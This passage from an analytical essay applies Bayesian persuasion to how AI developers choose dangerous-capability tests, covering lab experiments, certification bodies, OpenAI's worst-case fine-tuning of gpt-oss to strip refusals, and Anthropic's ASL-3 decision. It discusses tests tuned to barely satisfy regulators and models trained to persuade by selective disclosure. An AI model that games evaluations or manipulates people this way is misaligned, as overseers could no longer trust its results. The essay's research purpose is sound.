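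All this assumes that everyone sees the same result. Kamenica and Gentzkow's method also covers a sender who gives each receiver a separate message, as long as the sender's gains from the receivers add up and each receiver cares only about its own decision. At a prior of 0.05, such a developer would show the decision-maker nothing and run the test privately for buyers. It would then always get to deploy and would win the prize one time in ten, raising its expected payoff from 1.20 to 1.30. So the developer would rather demonstrate its model to investors in confidence than publish the results. Kamenica and Gentzkow warn that the method does not extend easily to private messages when receivers care about each other's actions, as investors would if they worried about a ban.

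### Rewards that rise faster than belief

A fixed prize is an extreme case. The reward may instead rise smoothly but more than proportionally with x, for example because most of the money goes to the company that customers are nearly sure has the best model. If the reward is λx², certainty (x = 1) is worth four times as much as an even chance (x = 1/2).

The developer's payoff is then 1 + λx² up to t and λx² beyond it. To see when a perfect test is best, we compare this curve with the straight line 1 + (λ − 1)x, which joins its two ends. Beyond t, the gap between the line and the curve is (1 − x)(1 + λx), which is never negative. Up to t, the line is on or above the curve as long as x is at most 1 − 1/λ. This holds all the way to t if

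λ ≥ 1/(1 − t)

Once λ exceeds this value, the developer prefers a perfect test at every prior. With a threshold of 0.1, the critical value is about 1.11, so the reward for showing capability with certainty has to be only slightly larger than the value of deployment. If λ is 2 and the prior is 0.05, a perfect test is worth 1.05, compared with 1.005 for no test. With the same λ and a prior of 0.4, a perfect test is worth 1.40, compared with 1.35 for the one-in-six test.

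A smaller reward still affects which test the developer chooses. The corner at t then lies above the line, and when the prior is above the threshold, the developer wants its usual one-sided test. When the prior is below the threshold, it now wants a test that leads to posteriors of 0 and t. At a prior of 0.05, for instance, the test would flag all 50 capable models out of 1,000 and 450 of the 950 weak ones. A flagged model would have a 10% chance of being capable, so the decision-maker would still deploy it. In the basic result, the developer was indifferent between a harmless test like this and no test. Even a slight advertising motive of this shape makes it choose the most informative harmless test, but with λ = 1 it gains only 0.0025 from doing so, which a small testing cost would outweigh.

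The reward could also rise quickly at first and then level off, if buyers pay almost as much for a rumour of great ability as for proof. The developer then has a further reason not to test a model that looks safe. Suppose buyers pay 3√x and the prior is 0.05. Without a test, the developer earns about 1.67, of which 0.67 comes from buyers who think the model might be capable. A perfect test would reduce the expected total to 1.10, because it would usually show them that it isn't. An advertising motive can therefore make a developer test more or less, depending on whether the reward rises faster or slower as buyers become more confident in the model's ability.

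### When the commercial skill is not the dangerous one

Buyers often want a capability that isn't dangerous, such as writing good software. If that capability were unrelated to the dangerous one, the developer could choose a separate test for each. It would choose a highly informative coding test if buyers paid extra for certainty, and a danger test no more informative than the decision-maker required.

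Coding ability and dangerous capabilities are usually correlated, so a good coding score makes a model look more dangerous. In *Private Private Information*, He, Sandomirskiy and Tamuz (2021) analyse the same problem in hiring. A recommender wants to tell an employer as much as possible about an applicant's qualifications without revealing anything about the applicant's age. The recommender can report the qualifications in full if they are unrelated to age, but the more closely the two are related, the less the recommender can report.

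A developer does not need that much secrecy, because it can let the estimate of danger rise to the deployment threshold. *Privacy-Constrained Signals* (Xu and Zhao, 2025) describes the most informative signals when the sender may reveal only a limited amount about a sensitive variable. The sender first releases the permitted information about that variable, revealing as little else as possible, and then adds whatever other information does not change the receiver's belief about it.

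Suppose 240 out of 1,000 models are strong at coding, and 60 of these are dangerous. No model that is weak at coding is dangerous. The prior probability of danger is 0.06, so with a threshold of 0.1 the decision-maker would approve without any test. The table compares four ways of advertising coding ability.

| Test | Result | Models | Strong at coding | Dangerous | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
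| Sharp coding test | Strong | 240 | 240 | 60 (25%) | Refuse |
| | Weak | 760 | 0 | 0 | Deploy |
| Blurred coding test | Strong | 600 | 240 | 60 (10%) | Deploy |
| | Weak | 400 | 0 | 0 | Deploy |
| Sharp coding test, then a danger test | Strong, passes | 200 | 200 | 20 (10%) | Deploy |
| | Strong, flagged | 40 | 40 | 40 (100%) | Refuse |
| | Weak | 760 | 0 | 0 | Deploy |
| Coding test that marks down dangerous models | Strong | 200 | 200 | 20 (10%) | Deploy |
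| | Weak | 800 | 40 | 40 (5%) | Deploy |

The sharp coding test blocks every model that does well on it. Blurring the test keeps deployment safe, but only 40% of the models it rates as strong are strong. The last test looks best for the developer, since it identifies 200 strong models and blocks none. It would still identify about 191 of them if the estimate of danger had to stay at exactly 0.06 after every result, as in He and colleagues' problem. But the evaluator would have to recognise most of the dangerous models and deliberately score them as weak coders, which is hard to do under public scrutiny.

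A more practical choice is to publish the sharp coding result and then run a danger test on the strong models. These models now have a 0.25 probability of being dangerous, so the developer needs a test that misses at most one dangerous model in three. The decision-maker would have approved this developer's model untested, so the developer needs the danger test only because it advertised the model's coding ability. A company that publishes a serious danger evaluation may therefore be offsetting the effect of its own marketing.

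In cybersecurity, the two capabilities are almost the same, so a bank and the regulator learn much the same thing from a published score. The developer can't raise the bank's belief without also raising the regulator's, and its choice again depends on whether the prize is worth more than deployment.

### Restricted release makes a flag less costly

In the prize model, a developer whose AI model looks dangerous can't release it at all. If the decision-maker instead lets selected partners use the AI model, the developer keeps a part k of the value of deployment, where full deployment is still worth 1. A developer that convinces buyers its AI model is capable then gives up only 1 − k, so it prefers the advertising test whenever λ is above 1 − k.

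With k = 0.7, a prize of 0.3 is enough, compared with 1 when the decision-maker refuses release outright. Suppose the prize is 0.5, c is 0.5 and the prior is 0.05. Without a test, the developer gets 1. If a flag meant no release, the advertising test would be worth 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95, so the developer would rather not test. If a flag means restricted release, the test is worth 0.9 + 0.1 × (0.7 + 0.5) = 1.02, so the developer is slightly better off testing. The limited first releases of OpenAI's GPT-2 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos may be real examples of this trade-off.

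The decision-maker might refuse even restricted release when it is almost sure that the model is dangerous. If it refuses above a posterior of 0.8, the developer in this example does best when outsiders think the model is probably dangerous but aren't certain. At a posterior between 0.5 and 0.8, buyers pay the prize and partners can still use the model. If the prior is already in that range, the developer wants no test. If the prior is above 0.8, the developer wants a one-sided test in which a pass lowers the posterior to 0.8.

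### What sellers reveal about ordinary products

Economists have long studied how much a company should let customers learn before they buy. In *On the Simple Economics of Advertising, Marketing, and Product Design*, Johnson and Myatt (2006) find that profit is often U-shaped in the spread of what customers would pay. In such cases, a company does best when customers either nearly agree, which suits a mass-market product, or differ greatly, which suits a niche one.

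More information about a product tends to widen the spread in what customers will pay for it. Suppose an AI service costs 4 per customer to run. It is worth 10 to half of the customers and 2 to the other half, and no customer knows which group they are in. If the company tells them nothing, everyone will pay 6 and it earns 2 per potential customer. If it lets them find out, it charges 10, sells to half of them and earns 3 per potential customer. If it offers only a poor trial, half of the customers might value the service at 6.67 and the other half at 5.33. The company then earns only 1.33, whether it sells to everyone at the lower price or to half of them at the higher one.

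In this example customers differ in how well the service suits them. If the only question is whether the model is capable, they all share one belief, and the company can adjust its price after the test. A poor test then no longer hurts the company, but an accurate one can still help. Suppose a capable model is worth 10 to everyone, a weak one is worth 2, and running it still costs 4. The company makes a profit of 6 on a capable model and doesn't sell a weak one. At a prior of 0.25, customers would pay just enough to cover the cost, so the company earns nothing without a test and 1.5 on average with a perfect one. The option not to sell makes the company's reward convex in belief, even though the price rises linearly with belief.

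A competing product gives a company another reason to reveal a lot. *Demonstrations and Price Competition in New Product Release* (Boleslavsky, Cotton and Gurnani, 2016) models a new product competing with an established one. The established product is worth 1 to everyone, while the new one is worth more than 1 to some customers and nothing to the rest. The company selling the new product chooses how much its demonstration reveals. Customers whom the product suits always come away with a good impression, and some of the others may too. Similarly, the advertising developer's test can pass an incapable model but never misses a capable one.

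If the company designs the demonstration before either company sets a price, it wants every customer to learn whether the new product suits them. Suppose the product suits 30% of customers and is worth 2 to them. The company's expected profit per customer is 0 with no demonstration, 0.18 with one that puts off half the customers the product doesn't suit, and 0.51 with a perfect one. After a perfect demonstration, 70% of customers know that the new product doesn't suit them, so the established company has less reason to cut its price to win the rest. The established company's profit also rises, from 0.4 with no demonstration to 0.7.

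If prices are already fixed, the new company wants only a convincing demonstration. At prices of 1 for the established product and 1.2 for the new one, the best demonstration leaves half of the customers with a good impression. The product suits 60% of them, so they expect it to be worth 1.2 and are just willing to buy. A perfect demonstration would sell it to only 30% of customers. (Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) published a one-page *Erratum* to the article.)

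The fixed prize for reaching c is like a valuation that a developer has already agreed with investors, subject to a convincing test. Such a developer wants a result that barely satisfies them. If it will instead negotiate the valuation after the test, it gains more from a stronger test, at least when greater certainty attracts disproportionately more money.

### When developers compete

Suppose two developers each have a model with a 20% chance of being capable, and a customer will choose whichever model looks more likely to be capable. If one developer runs no test, the other can run a test that has about a 95% chance of raising the estimate for its own model to 21%, which wins the customer, and otherwise lowers the estimate to 0%.

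A rival can slightly beat any estimate it can predict. In equilibrium, each developer therefore runs a test with finely graded scores, after which the customer's estimate is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.4. With three developers the range extends to 0.6, and with five to 1, though low estimates become more common than high ones. *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020) proves that contests like this have exactly one symmetric equilibrium, in which each sender discloses more as the number of rivals grows, approaching full disclosure. According to *Competition in Information Disclosure*, a sender also discloses more aggressively when its opponent is stronger.

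The deployment threshold limits this competition. If each model has a prior of 0.05, two developers can compete without pushing either estimate above 0.1. Three would push estimates as high as 0.15, and a developer with an estimate that high would not be allowed to deploy its model, even though it had won the customer.

Rivalry can also reduce disclosure. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011), in *Competition in Persuasion*, give an example with two drug companies, each of which can either reveal how well its own drug works or reveal nothing. For any consumer, each drug has a 20% chance of working well. Half of consumers always buy the drug that looks better, and the other half buy a drug only if it has more than a 50% chance of working well. The table shows the share of all consumers who buy a company's drug.

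| | Rival reveals nothing | Rival reveals everything |
|---|---|---|
| Company reveals nothing | 25% | 40% |
| Company reveals everything | 20% | 34% |

Each company does better by revealing nothing, whatever its rival does, although both would sell more if both revealed everything. If they merged their testing, they would choose full disclosure. The example depends on each company having only two options, revealing everything or revealing nothing. With intermediate tests available, either company could gain a slight advantage over a rival that revealed nothing, as the AI developers did above.

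Gentzkow and Kamenica also give a general condition under which senders never disclose less when they compete than when they collude, whatever their preferences. Each sender must be able to bring about on its own, whatever the others disclose, any more informative outcome that all of them could produce together. If this condition fails, collusion would be more informative than competition for some preferences.

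The drug companies fail the condition because each can test only its own product. If they could also test each other's, each would want to expose weaknesses in its rival's drug, and full disclosure would be an equilibrium. AI developers are in between. They can test a rival's released model and publish the results, but they usually can't switch off that model's safeguards, and they can't test unreleased models. Competition is therefore more likely to expose weaknesses in released models than to improve the tests that decide whether a new model is released.

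A race to publish can also make tests less thorough. In another of Gentzkow and Kamenica's examples, two news companies each choose between a fast report and a thorough one. Thorough reporting takes longer, and the delay reveals how good a company's reporters are. Because most reporters are not very good, a company usually looks better if it publishes fast and leaves readers unsure of its reporters' quality. When both companies care little about informing the public, both publish fast, although they would do better if both were thorough. An embargo on early publication makes thorough reporting more attractive, because speed no longer helps either company. A minimum testing period before every release might have a similar effect on AI developers.

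Gentzkow and Kamenica assume that disclosure is free and that everyone discloses at the same time. If tests are costly and several developers would benefit from the same finding, each may wait for another to run them. If developers disclose in turn, each may stay quiet for fear of provoking the next developer into revealing more. Still, in *Competition in Persuasion: An Experiment*, Wu and Ye had two competing senders disclose publicly one after the other, and together they revealed more than a single sender did.

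## What laboratory games and certification markets show

Economists have tested the theory of persuasion mostly in laboratory games, where they can set the prior, the payoffs and the available tests, and so work out exactly what a sender should do. The participants are usually students playing for a few dollars. Field evidence is scarcer because outsiders can rarely observe what a real applicant knew, what it wanted, or which other tests it could have chosen.

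### A game with three balls

*Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2021) reports one of the most thorough of these experiments, with 384 students at New York University. A computer draws a ball from an urn that holds one red ball and two blue ones. The receiver earns $2 for guessing its colour correctly, and the sender earns $2 whenever the receiver guesses red. Before the draw, the sender decides how often each colour of ball will produce a red message, a blue message or an empty one. The receiver sees this plan and the message, then guesses.

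In AI testing, a red ball corresponds to a safe model, a red message to a pass, and a guess of red to permission to deploy. The prior probability of danger is 2/3 and the deployment threshold is 1/2. The best test for the sender, here the developer, passes every safe model and half the dangerous ones.

The plan was fully binding in some sessions. In others, the message followed it 80% or 20% of the time. Otherwise, the message followed a second plan, which the sender made after seeing the ball and which was hidden from the receiver. Some senders could send any message, even a false one, while others could leave the message empty but could not name the wrong colour.

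The table shows how informative the senders' messages were, measured by the correlation between the ball's colour and the guess of a receiver who reasons correctly. The correlation is 0 for a useless test and 1 for a perfect one.

| | Plan binding 20% of the time | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying allowed, predicted | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Lying allowed, observed | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| Lying not allowed, predicted | 1 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
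| Lying not allowed, observed | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.77 |

Theory predicts that commitment makes senders more informative if they can lie, because nobody believes them without it. It predicts that commitment makes senders less informative if they cannot lie, because without it receivers treat an empty message as bad news, so senders have to reveal everything. Both effects appeared, but they were smaller than predicted.

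The last column shows that senders were more than twice as informative under a ban on lying, even though the ban should make no difference when the plan is fully binding. Fréchette and colleagues see this as a new argument for making it harder to misreport information. For AI, the result suggests that a rule against faking results could improve tests even when developers already have to commit to a test in advance.

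Much of the gap comes from senders who behaved as if they had no commitment power even when they did, which the experimenters call commitment blindness. When lying was allowed and the plan was binding 80% of the time, about 30% of the observed strategies were commitment blind. These senders planned to send a red message whatever the ball's color, which is like offering a test that every model passes. Another 46% of strategies were close to the theoretical optimum. When lying was not allowed, a third of strategies were commitment blind, but there the mistake led senders to reveal almost everything. The experiment cannot show whether these people misunderstood commitment, misjudged the receivers, or just copied into the first stage what made sense in the second.

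Many senders also went back on their plans when they could. With lying allowed and a plan that was binding 80% of the time, the correlation was 0.43 for the announced plans and 0.02 for the revised ones. Receivers seem to have expected this. When the plan was fully binding, they were 40 percentage points more likely to guess red after a red message if the plan made red the more likely colour than if it did not. When the plan was binding only 20% of the time, the difference was 6 points. A regulator who suspects that a developer can quietly change its test after seeing early results has the same reason to discount the announced design.

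The students earned an average of about $37 for 25 paid rounds, including a $10 attendance fee. They also knew the prior exactly and learned the ball's true colour after every round. An AI developer and a regulator may disagree about the prior, and they may never find out whether a model they kept off the market was dangerous. The experiment therefore shows how people choose tests once they agree on the odds, but in AI, agreeing on the odds may be harder than choosing a test.

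### Raising the threshold

One of the theory's better-supported predictions is that a stricter decision-maker gets a more informative test. Fréchette and colleagues tested this directly in an extra treatment with 72 students, described in *Supplement to “Rules and Commitment in Communication”* (2022). Plans were fully binding and lying was allowed. Receivers still earned $2 for correctly guessing blue, but only 67 cents for correctly guessing red, so guessing red was worthwhile only if the probability of red was at least 3/4, instead of 1/2. In AI terms, the deployment threshold fell from 1/2 to 1/4.

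The sender's best test now passes only one blue ball in six. Because this makes it harder for the sender to win, the experimenters raised the reward for a guess of red from $2 to $3, which kept the sender's expected earnings at $1.33 a round.

The correlation used above depends on the receiver's threshold, so it is a poor way to compare the two treatments. The supplement instead uses the average posterior probability of red when the ball is red minus the average when it is blue. This difference is 0 for a useless test and 1 for a perfect one.

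| Probability of red the receiver needs | Blue balls that pass the best test | Predicted informativeness | Observed informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 in 2 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 3/4 | 1 in 6 | 0.63 | 0.42 |

Senders chose more informative tests when the receiver was harder to persuade, and the difference was statistically significant (p < 0.01). The whole distribution of senders shifted upwards, so a few unusual senders don't explain the result. But the increase was only about a third of what the theory predicts, because senders revealed slightly too much at the lenient threshold and far too little at the strict one.

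(At the lenient threshold, the correlation was below its prediction while this measure is above. The correlation gives no credit for evidence too weak to change a guess, whereas this measure counts all evidence.)

A one-sided test with an informativeness of 0.42 illustrates the shortfall. It would pass about 32% of blue balls, and a pass would raise the probability of red to only 0.61, so a receiver who needed 0.75 would ignore it. The average combines very different senders. A large group chose tests close to the best one. A smaller group chose tests that would have worked at the old threshold but were now too weak to persuade a receiver who reasoned correctly. Others were commitment blind, and the rest followed no clear pattern.

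If developers are like these students, some will offer better tests when a regulator tightens its threshold, while others will offer tests that no longer justify approval. A company that lost a launch this way would have a much stronger reason to adjust than a student who lost $3, but far fewer chances to learn.

The sender's task was equally complicated in both treatments, so confusion about a harder task cannot explain the shift. The reward changed along with the threshold, but in theory a larger reward for the same guess does not affect which test is best. Both thresholds are very lenient for a severe danger, however, and the experiment does not show how senders would respond to one of 0.1 or 0.01. The stricter threshold also came from the receivers' own payoffs, so the experiment did not test whether senders would believe a decision-maker who announced a stricter threshold than it would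 really apply.

### Learning to choose the best test

Nguyen (2017), in *Bayesian Persuasion: Evidence from the Laboratory*, used a simpler game with 144 students at the University of Arizona. The sender gets two red cards and three blue ones and puts each into a red or a blue envelope. The receiver sees how the sender filled all the envelopes and guesses the colour of the card in the one the computer picks. The sender again wins if the guess is red.

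In pilot sessions with 16 paid rounds, the senders' choices looked random. For the main sessions, Nguyen cut the options to four ways of filling the envelopes, extended play to 80 paid rounds, and showed senders each option's average payoff so far. About a third of senders chose the best option at first, and about 70% did by the end. Receivers behaved as the theory predicts in 91% of rounds.

The average again combines people who behaved quite differently. About half the senders settled on the best option, a quarter settled on another, and a quarter never settled, according to Shih En Lu's (2017) *Discussion of “Bayesian Persuasion: Evidence from the Laboratory”*.

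The students played 80 rounds with a running table of results. AI developers release a few major models a year, and the tests, the rules and the models all change between releases. But developers can hire people to work out the best test, whereas the students had about an hour. It is hard to say which difference matters more.

Language models can also learn to persuade. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) had models argue for a claim to another model, which then reported how far it agreed. Stronger models, such as DeepSeek-R1, changed the receiver's position more and adapted what they disclosed as the exchange went on. Reinforcement learning made even a small model much more persuasive. These results fit the idea that better reasoners disclose selectively, but they are weak evidence about the choice of tests. In the training set-up, the sender knows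 the truth before it writes and produces arguments instead of committing to a test whose result it cannot control.

### When a pass leaves the receiver indifferent

In the basic result, the developer's best test leaves the decision-maker exactly indifferent between approving and rejecting after a pass, and the decision-maker then approves. Nguyen's game shows what happens when receivers, who play the decision-maker's role, do not approve when indifferent.

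If the sender puts both red cards and two of the blue ones into red envelopes, a red envelope is equally likely to hold either colour. The sender would win 80% of the time if every receiver guessed red on seeing a red envelope. Shih En Lu reports that receivers do so only about 60% of the time, which reduces the sender's chance to 48%. A sender who puts just one blue card with the two red ones wins about 60% of the time, because a red envelope then has a 2/3 chance of holding a red card and receivers nearly always guess red. Nguyen therefore counted this sharper test as the best one, and most senders learned to choose it.

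With only five cards, a sender cannot aim for a probability of 51%. A developer with finer control could, but 51% might not be enough, because receivers in the laboratory apply different thresholds. In a version of Fréchette and colleagues' game with 70 students and no empty message, receivers guessed red 57% of the time when red was the likelier colour and 11% of the time when it wasn't. For nearly nine in ten receivers, a single personal threshold explained more than 80% of their guesses. Only a quarter had thresholds within five percentage points of the correct one. Some wanted much stronger evidence, and others accepted too little.

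A sender facing such people, like a developer that does not know the decision-maker's threshold, should choose a sharper test. In the main version of the game, the best reply to the actual receivers has a correlation of 0.60 instead of 0.50, which corresponds to passing about 37% of blue balls instead of half. This test still earned the sender more than a perfect test would, and a perfect test earned more than a useless one. The theory's main claim therefore holds, but the sender's best test is somewhat more convincing than the bare minimum the theory prescribes.

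As with an uncertain threshold, the decision-maker gains from the sharper test. With it, a receiver who reasons correctly would guess the right colour 75% of the time, compared with 67% without any test. But senders will choose it only if they notice how unpredictable receivers are. Many of the students did not, since their tests were on average less informative by this measure than even the theory predicts.

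Arithmetic mistakes only partly explain why receivers resist. In *Bayesian Persuasion and Reciprocity Concern* (2018), Au and Li had senders choose the posterior probabilities directly, so receivers had nothing to calculate. Receivers still responded less to the evidence than the theory predicts. As Wu and Ye summarise the explanation, receivers see a sender who provides little information as unkind and punish the sender by ignoring the advice. A public that felt a company had run the weakest test it could get away with might react the same way. A regulator that has to justify its decisions in court has less freedom to react like this.

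Receivers were more cooperative in an experiment with an audience of two, reported in Ziegler's *Persuading an audience* (2023). The sender recommends whether each receiver should invest, and wants both to invest whatever the conditions. When the theory predicts that receivers will follow every recommendation, they followed 78% to 90% of them, depending on how hard the sender pushed. When it predicts that they won't follow them all, they followed 66%. The typical human sender chose recommendations that receivers were only just willing to follow, and senders who didn't do this tended to push harder. Senders underestimated how much pushing harder would put receivers off.

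Ziegler also found that public recommendations worked better, relative to private ones, than the theory predicts. People invested less after privately receiving a bad recommendation that the other receiver did not get. A developer that shows its results confidentially to selected investors may lose some of their trust for a similar reason, although investors usually have better ways to check what they hear.

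### Senders who have already won

In all these games, a sender who provides no information loses, so the games can't be used to test the prediction that a developer already sure of approval will avoid informative tests. Wu and Ye's experiment was designed to study competition, but it includes a case in which the sender is already sure of approval.

A box holds three red balls and seven blue ones. The first sender wants the receiver to guess red, and in some sessions a second sender wants the receiver to guess blue. Each sender can choose a perfect test, a noisy test that favours that sender's colour, or no test. Without a rival, the first sender's best choice is the noisy test, which passes every red ball and one in five blue balls. Senders chose it 66% of the time, and 70% in the last ten of 30 rounds. A pass raises the probability of red to 68%, well above the point of indifference between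 the two guesses, and receivers followed it 86% of the time.

When there are two senders and the first runs no test, the receiver will guess blue anyway, so the second sender is like a developer whose model the decision-maker already accepts. The second sender should win every time if it runs no test, but would win only 76% of the time with its noisy test and 70% with a perfect one. Yet second senders in this position declined to test only 33% of the time, rising to 49% in the last ten rounds.

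The evidence is thin, because the case arose in only about 180 rounds and a win was worth just $1. Some students may have chosen a test because they felt they were supposed to. Still, about half the senders' choices were wrong even after 20 rounds of practice. A developer that runs a test that could block a model everyone was ready to approve may therefore be making a mistake, and the choice does not prove that the developer cares about the harm or wants to advertise.

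With two senders, a receiver who reasoned correctly could have guessed the colour 95.6% of the time, up from 87.9% with one sender but below the 100% that the theory predicts for two. Nearly three-quarters of the improvement came from the second sender's own tests. First senders used the noisy test 18 percentage points less often, but the increase in their use of the perfect test was too small to distinguish from chance. The threat of contradiction was weak because second senders and receivers made mistakes. First senders earned as much from the noisy test as from the perfect one.

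The second sender is more like a critic who wants the release refused than a competing developer with its own model. The result suggests that such a critic helps a regulator mainly by running tests, and only a little by making the developer choose better ones.

### Do stronger applicants pick friendlier certifiers?

Some of the field evidence comes from organisations that endorse technical standards, such as the World Wide Web Consortium and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. In Lerner and Tirole's theory, the sponsor of an attractive technology picks a certifier friendly to sponsors and makes few concessions to users.

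Chiao and colleagues built a database of nearly 60 such organisations, mostly in computing, telecommunications and electronics, and scored their policies. An organisation gets one point for sponsor-friendliness for each of four features:

- it is a special interest group, which often admits only holders of relevant patents;
- all its members are companies;
- it approves standards by simple majority;
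- it was founded after 1995, the median date in the sample.

A second score counts the concessions it demands from sponsors, such as free or reasonably priced patent licences and binding rules for settling disputes.

The friendliness and concession scores have a correlation of −0.53, so friendlier organisations tend to demand fewer concessions, as the theory predicts. Those that require royalty-free licences have an average friendliness score of 0.6, compared with 1.6 for the rest. The relationship holds after controlling for the field of technology.

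Chiao and colleagues found a closer relationship in fields with many organisations. If organisations on the users' side could simply demand more when sponsors had few alternatives, the relationship should be closest in fields with few organisations. The result therefore fits Chiao and colleagues' own theory better than this simpler explanation, but it comes from splitting an already small sample into groups of 29 and 26.

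The database describes organisations and contains no individual applications, so none of this shows that stronger applicants choose friendlier certifiers. The researchers also could not observe how good each technology was. As a proxy, they used the maturity of the standards in an organisation's field, reasoning that technologies become more attractive to users as technical uncertainties are settled. Organisations in mature fields average 1.7 points for friendliness, compared with 1.1 elsewhere. The difference is in the predicted direction but just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06). The paper also reports a regression on maturity whose printed coefficient is negative, although the text describes the relationship as positive. This may be a labelling error, but it makes already weak evidence harder to rely on.

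Even a clear result could have other explanations. For example, mature fields may attract more corporate consortia for reasons unrelated to the quality of any one proposal. The researchers found organisations by following references from one list to another, so they could not say how representative the sample was. The sample also leaves out organisations that had closed, perhaps because they were so friendly that users stopped believing them.

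The sponsors had real money at stake. IBM alone spent an estimated half a billion dollars on developing standards in 2005, and a company whose patents end up in a standard can collect royalties for years. But sponsors usually want their technology to look as good as possible, whereas an AI developer may want its model to look weak to a regulator and powerful to investors. Sponsors could also choose among many organisations, since the typical one in the sample had about 14 others working in its field. If an AI developer can choose among only two or three qualified evaluators, its choice will reveal much less about how safe it thinks its model is.

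## Tests run to show that a model is safe enough to deploy

To compare the theory with what AI developers have done, we need to know how dangerous outsiders thought a model was before the test and which result would have stopped its release. Developers publish neither, so we have to infer both from what they and their critics wrote at the time. In the 2025 cases below, the developer's leadership decided whether to release the model, under a policy the company had written. The theory therefore applies only to the extent that the people who wanted to launch had to convince someone else, such as safety staff, customers or the public.

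### A worst-case test of an open-weight model

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download and modify it. A company that runs a model on its own computers can block suspicious requests or withdraw the model. It can do neither once people have downloaded the weights, and those people can retrain the model to stop refusing harmful requests.

Outsiders had good reason to doubt that gpt-oss was safe. In July OpenAI had treated another product, ChatGPT agent, as possibly reaching the "High" level of biological danger under the Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. A model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. Since OpenAI could not undo the release of gpt-oss, it presumably wanted to be fairly sure that the model fell below it. The prior probability of danger was therefore likely above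 a strict deployment threshold, and in theory a developer in that position wants an informative test.

Developers of earlier open-weight models had reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) pointed out that a determined attacker would not use the model as released. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, they tried to make it as dangerous as they could. They assumed that an attacker had technical skill, could collect training data and could spend millions of dollars on computing, but could not have built a model like gpt-oss from scratch.

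They first trained the model further, rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. This brought refusals close to 0% without hurting its general abilities. They then trained it for each kind of danger. For biology, they improved its web searching and gave it specialist datasets, as well as laboratory protocols containing errors that the model had to find, which another OpenAI model, o3, had inserted. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to retrieve a hidden string. The model could use standard hacking tools and the web, apart from sites that gave away the answers.

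They compared the result with o3, which OpenAI had judged below High, and with three open-weight models from Chinese companies. The table gives the biology results. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, helped run the tests in the last row.

| Biology test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against the open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Long questions on creating a biological threat | Worse | Within the margin of error of all three |
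| Obscure practical knowledge | One point better | Comparable to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Worse | Significantly better than all three |
| Four SecureBio tests, on average | About equal | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528, the only one tested |

In cybersecurity, the extra training made little difference. The model did no better than o3 on any test, and neither completed an attack on a simulated network without hints. Most failures came from weak general skills, such as time management or tool use. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve 75% of them.

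OpenAI chose the stronger option for most of the factors that can weaken a test. It removed the model's refusals, supplied tools, allowed repeated attempts and put a lot of effort into elicitation. However, the cyber training included no previously unknown flaws in real software, the tools were basic, and most of the biology tasks were harmless stand-ins for dangerous ones.

The choice of comparison models matters too. Wallace and colleagues did not give the other open-weight models the same dangerous training, which makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it should. But a result below o3 is less reassuring than it sounds, because OpenAI had written in July that its previous models were already on the cusp of High. Wallace and colleagues also warn that if each open-weight release only has to be about as capable as the last, small increases could add up to a dangerous level. Their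 summary describes gpt-oss as at most marginally better than existing open-weight models in biology, which is hard to reconcile with its clear lead in troubleshooting.

These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. The case fits the prediction that doubt leads to a strong test, but a developer that expects to bear enough of the harm would choose such a test whatever outsiders believed. We may also know about this case only because the model passed, since OpenAI might have withheld both the model and the paper if the fine-tuned version had been dangerous.

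The kinds of error fit the theory less well. In the basic result, the test is one-sided and a flag proves danger. OpenAI's cyber tests work the other way round. According to Wallace and colleagues, a poor score strongly indicates that a model lacks skills it would need for autonomous attacks, but a good score does not guarantee that it has reached High. This resembles the toughest of Gill and Sgroi's tests, which no bad product passes. OpenAI may have had little choice, since it is much easier to show with a practice exercise that a skill is missing than that a real attack would succeed.

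### Safeguards in place of a conclusive result

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it did not know whether the model was dangerous by its own definition. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy requires stronger protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), for a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The threshold for releasing a model without these protections is strict, because Anthropic must first determine that the model is sufficiently far below that level.

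Outsiders had some warning that Opus 4 might not be far enough below the danger level. Anthropic had found that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was, but had said that future models might soon cross that level. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that after that launch the company decided to protect its next, most advanced model even if it had not yet established that the safeguards were needed. It therefore decided on the safeguards before the tests of Opus 4 could show whether they were necessary.

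One of those tests measured directly how much the model helped people. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group used only basic internet resources, and another could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. With groups this small, only a large difference could be distinguished from chance.

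The overall results were mixed. The Stack quotes Anthropic as finding that expert testers saw substantially increased risk in parts of the process, but that the model also made critical errors that would have stopped many real attackers. Outside testers told Anthropic that Opus 4 performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested before.

Anthropic could have kept testing until it had a clear answer, but it says that determining a model's status takes longer as the model approaches the threshold. In the earlier example, seventeen attempts were enough because a safe model never solved the task. If a safe model solved it one time in twenty and a dangerous model one time in ten, it would take more than a hundred attempts to keep both error rates down to one in six.

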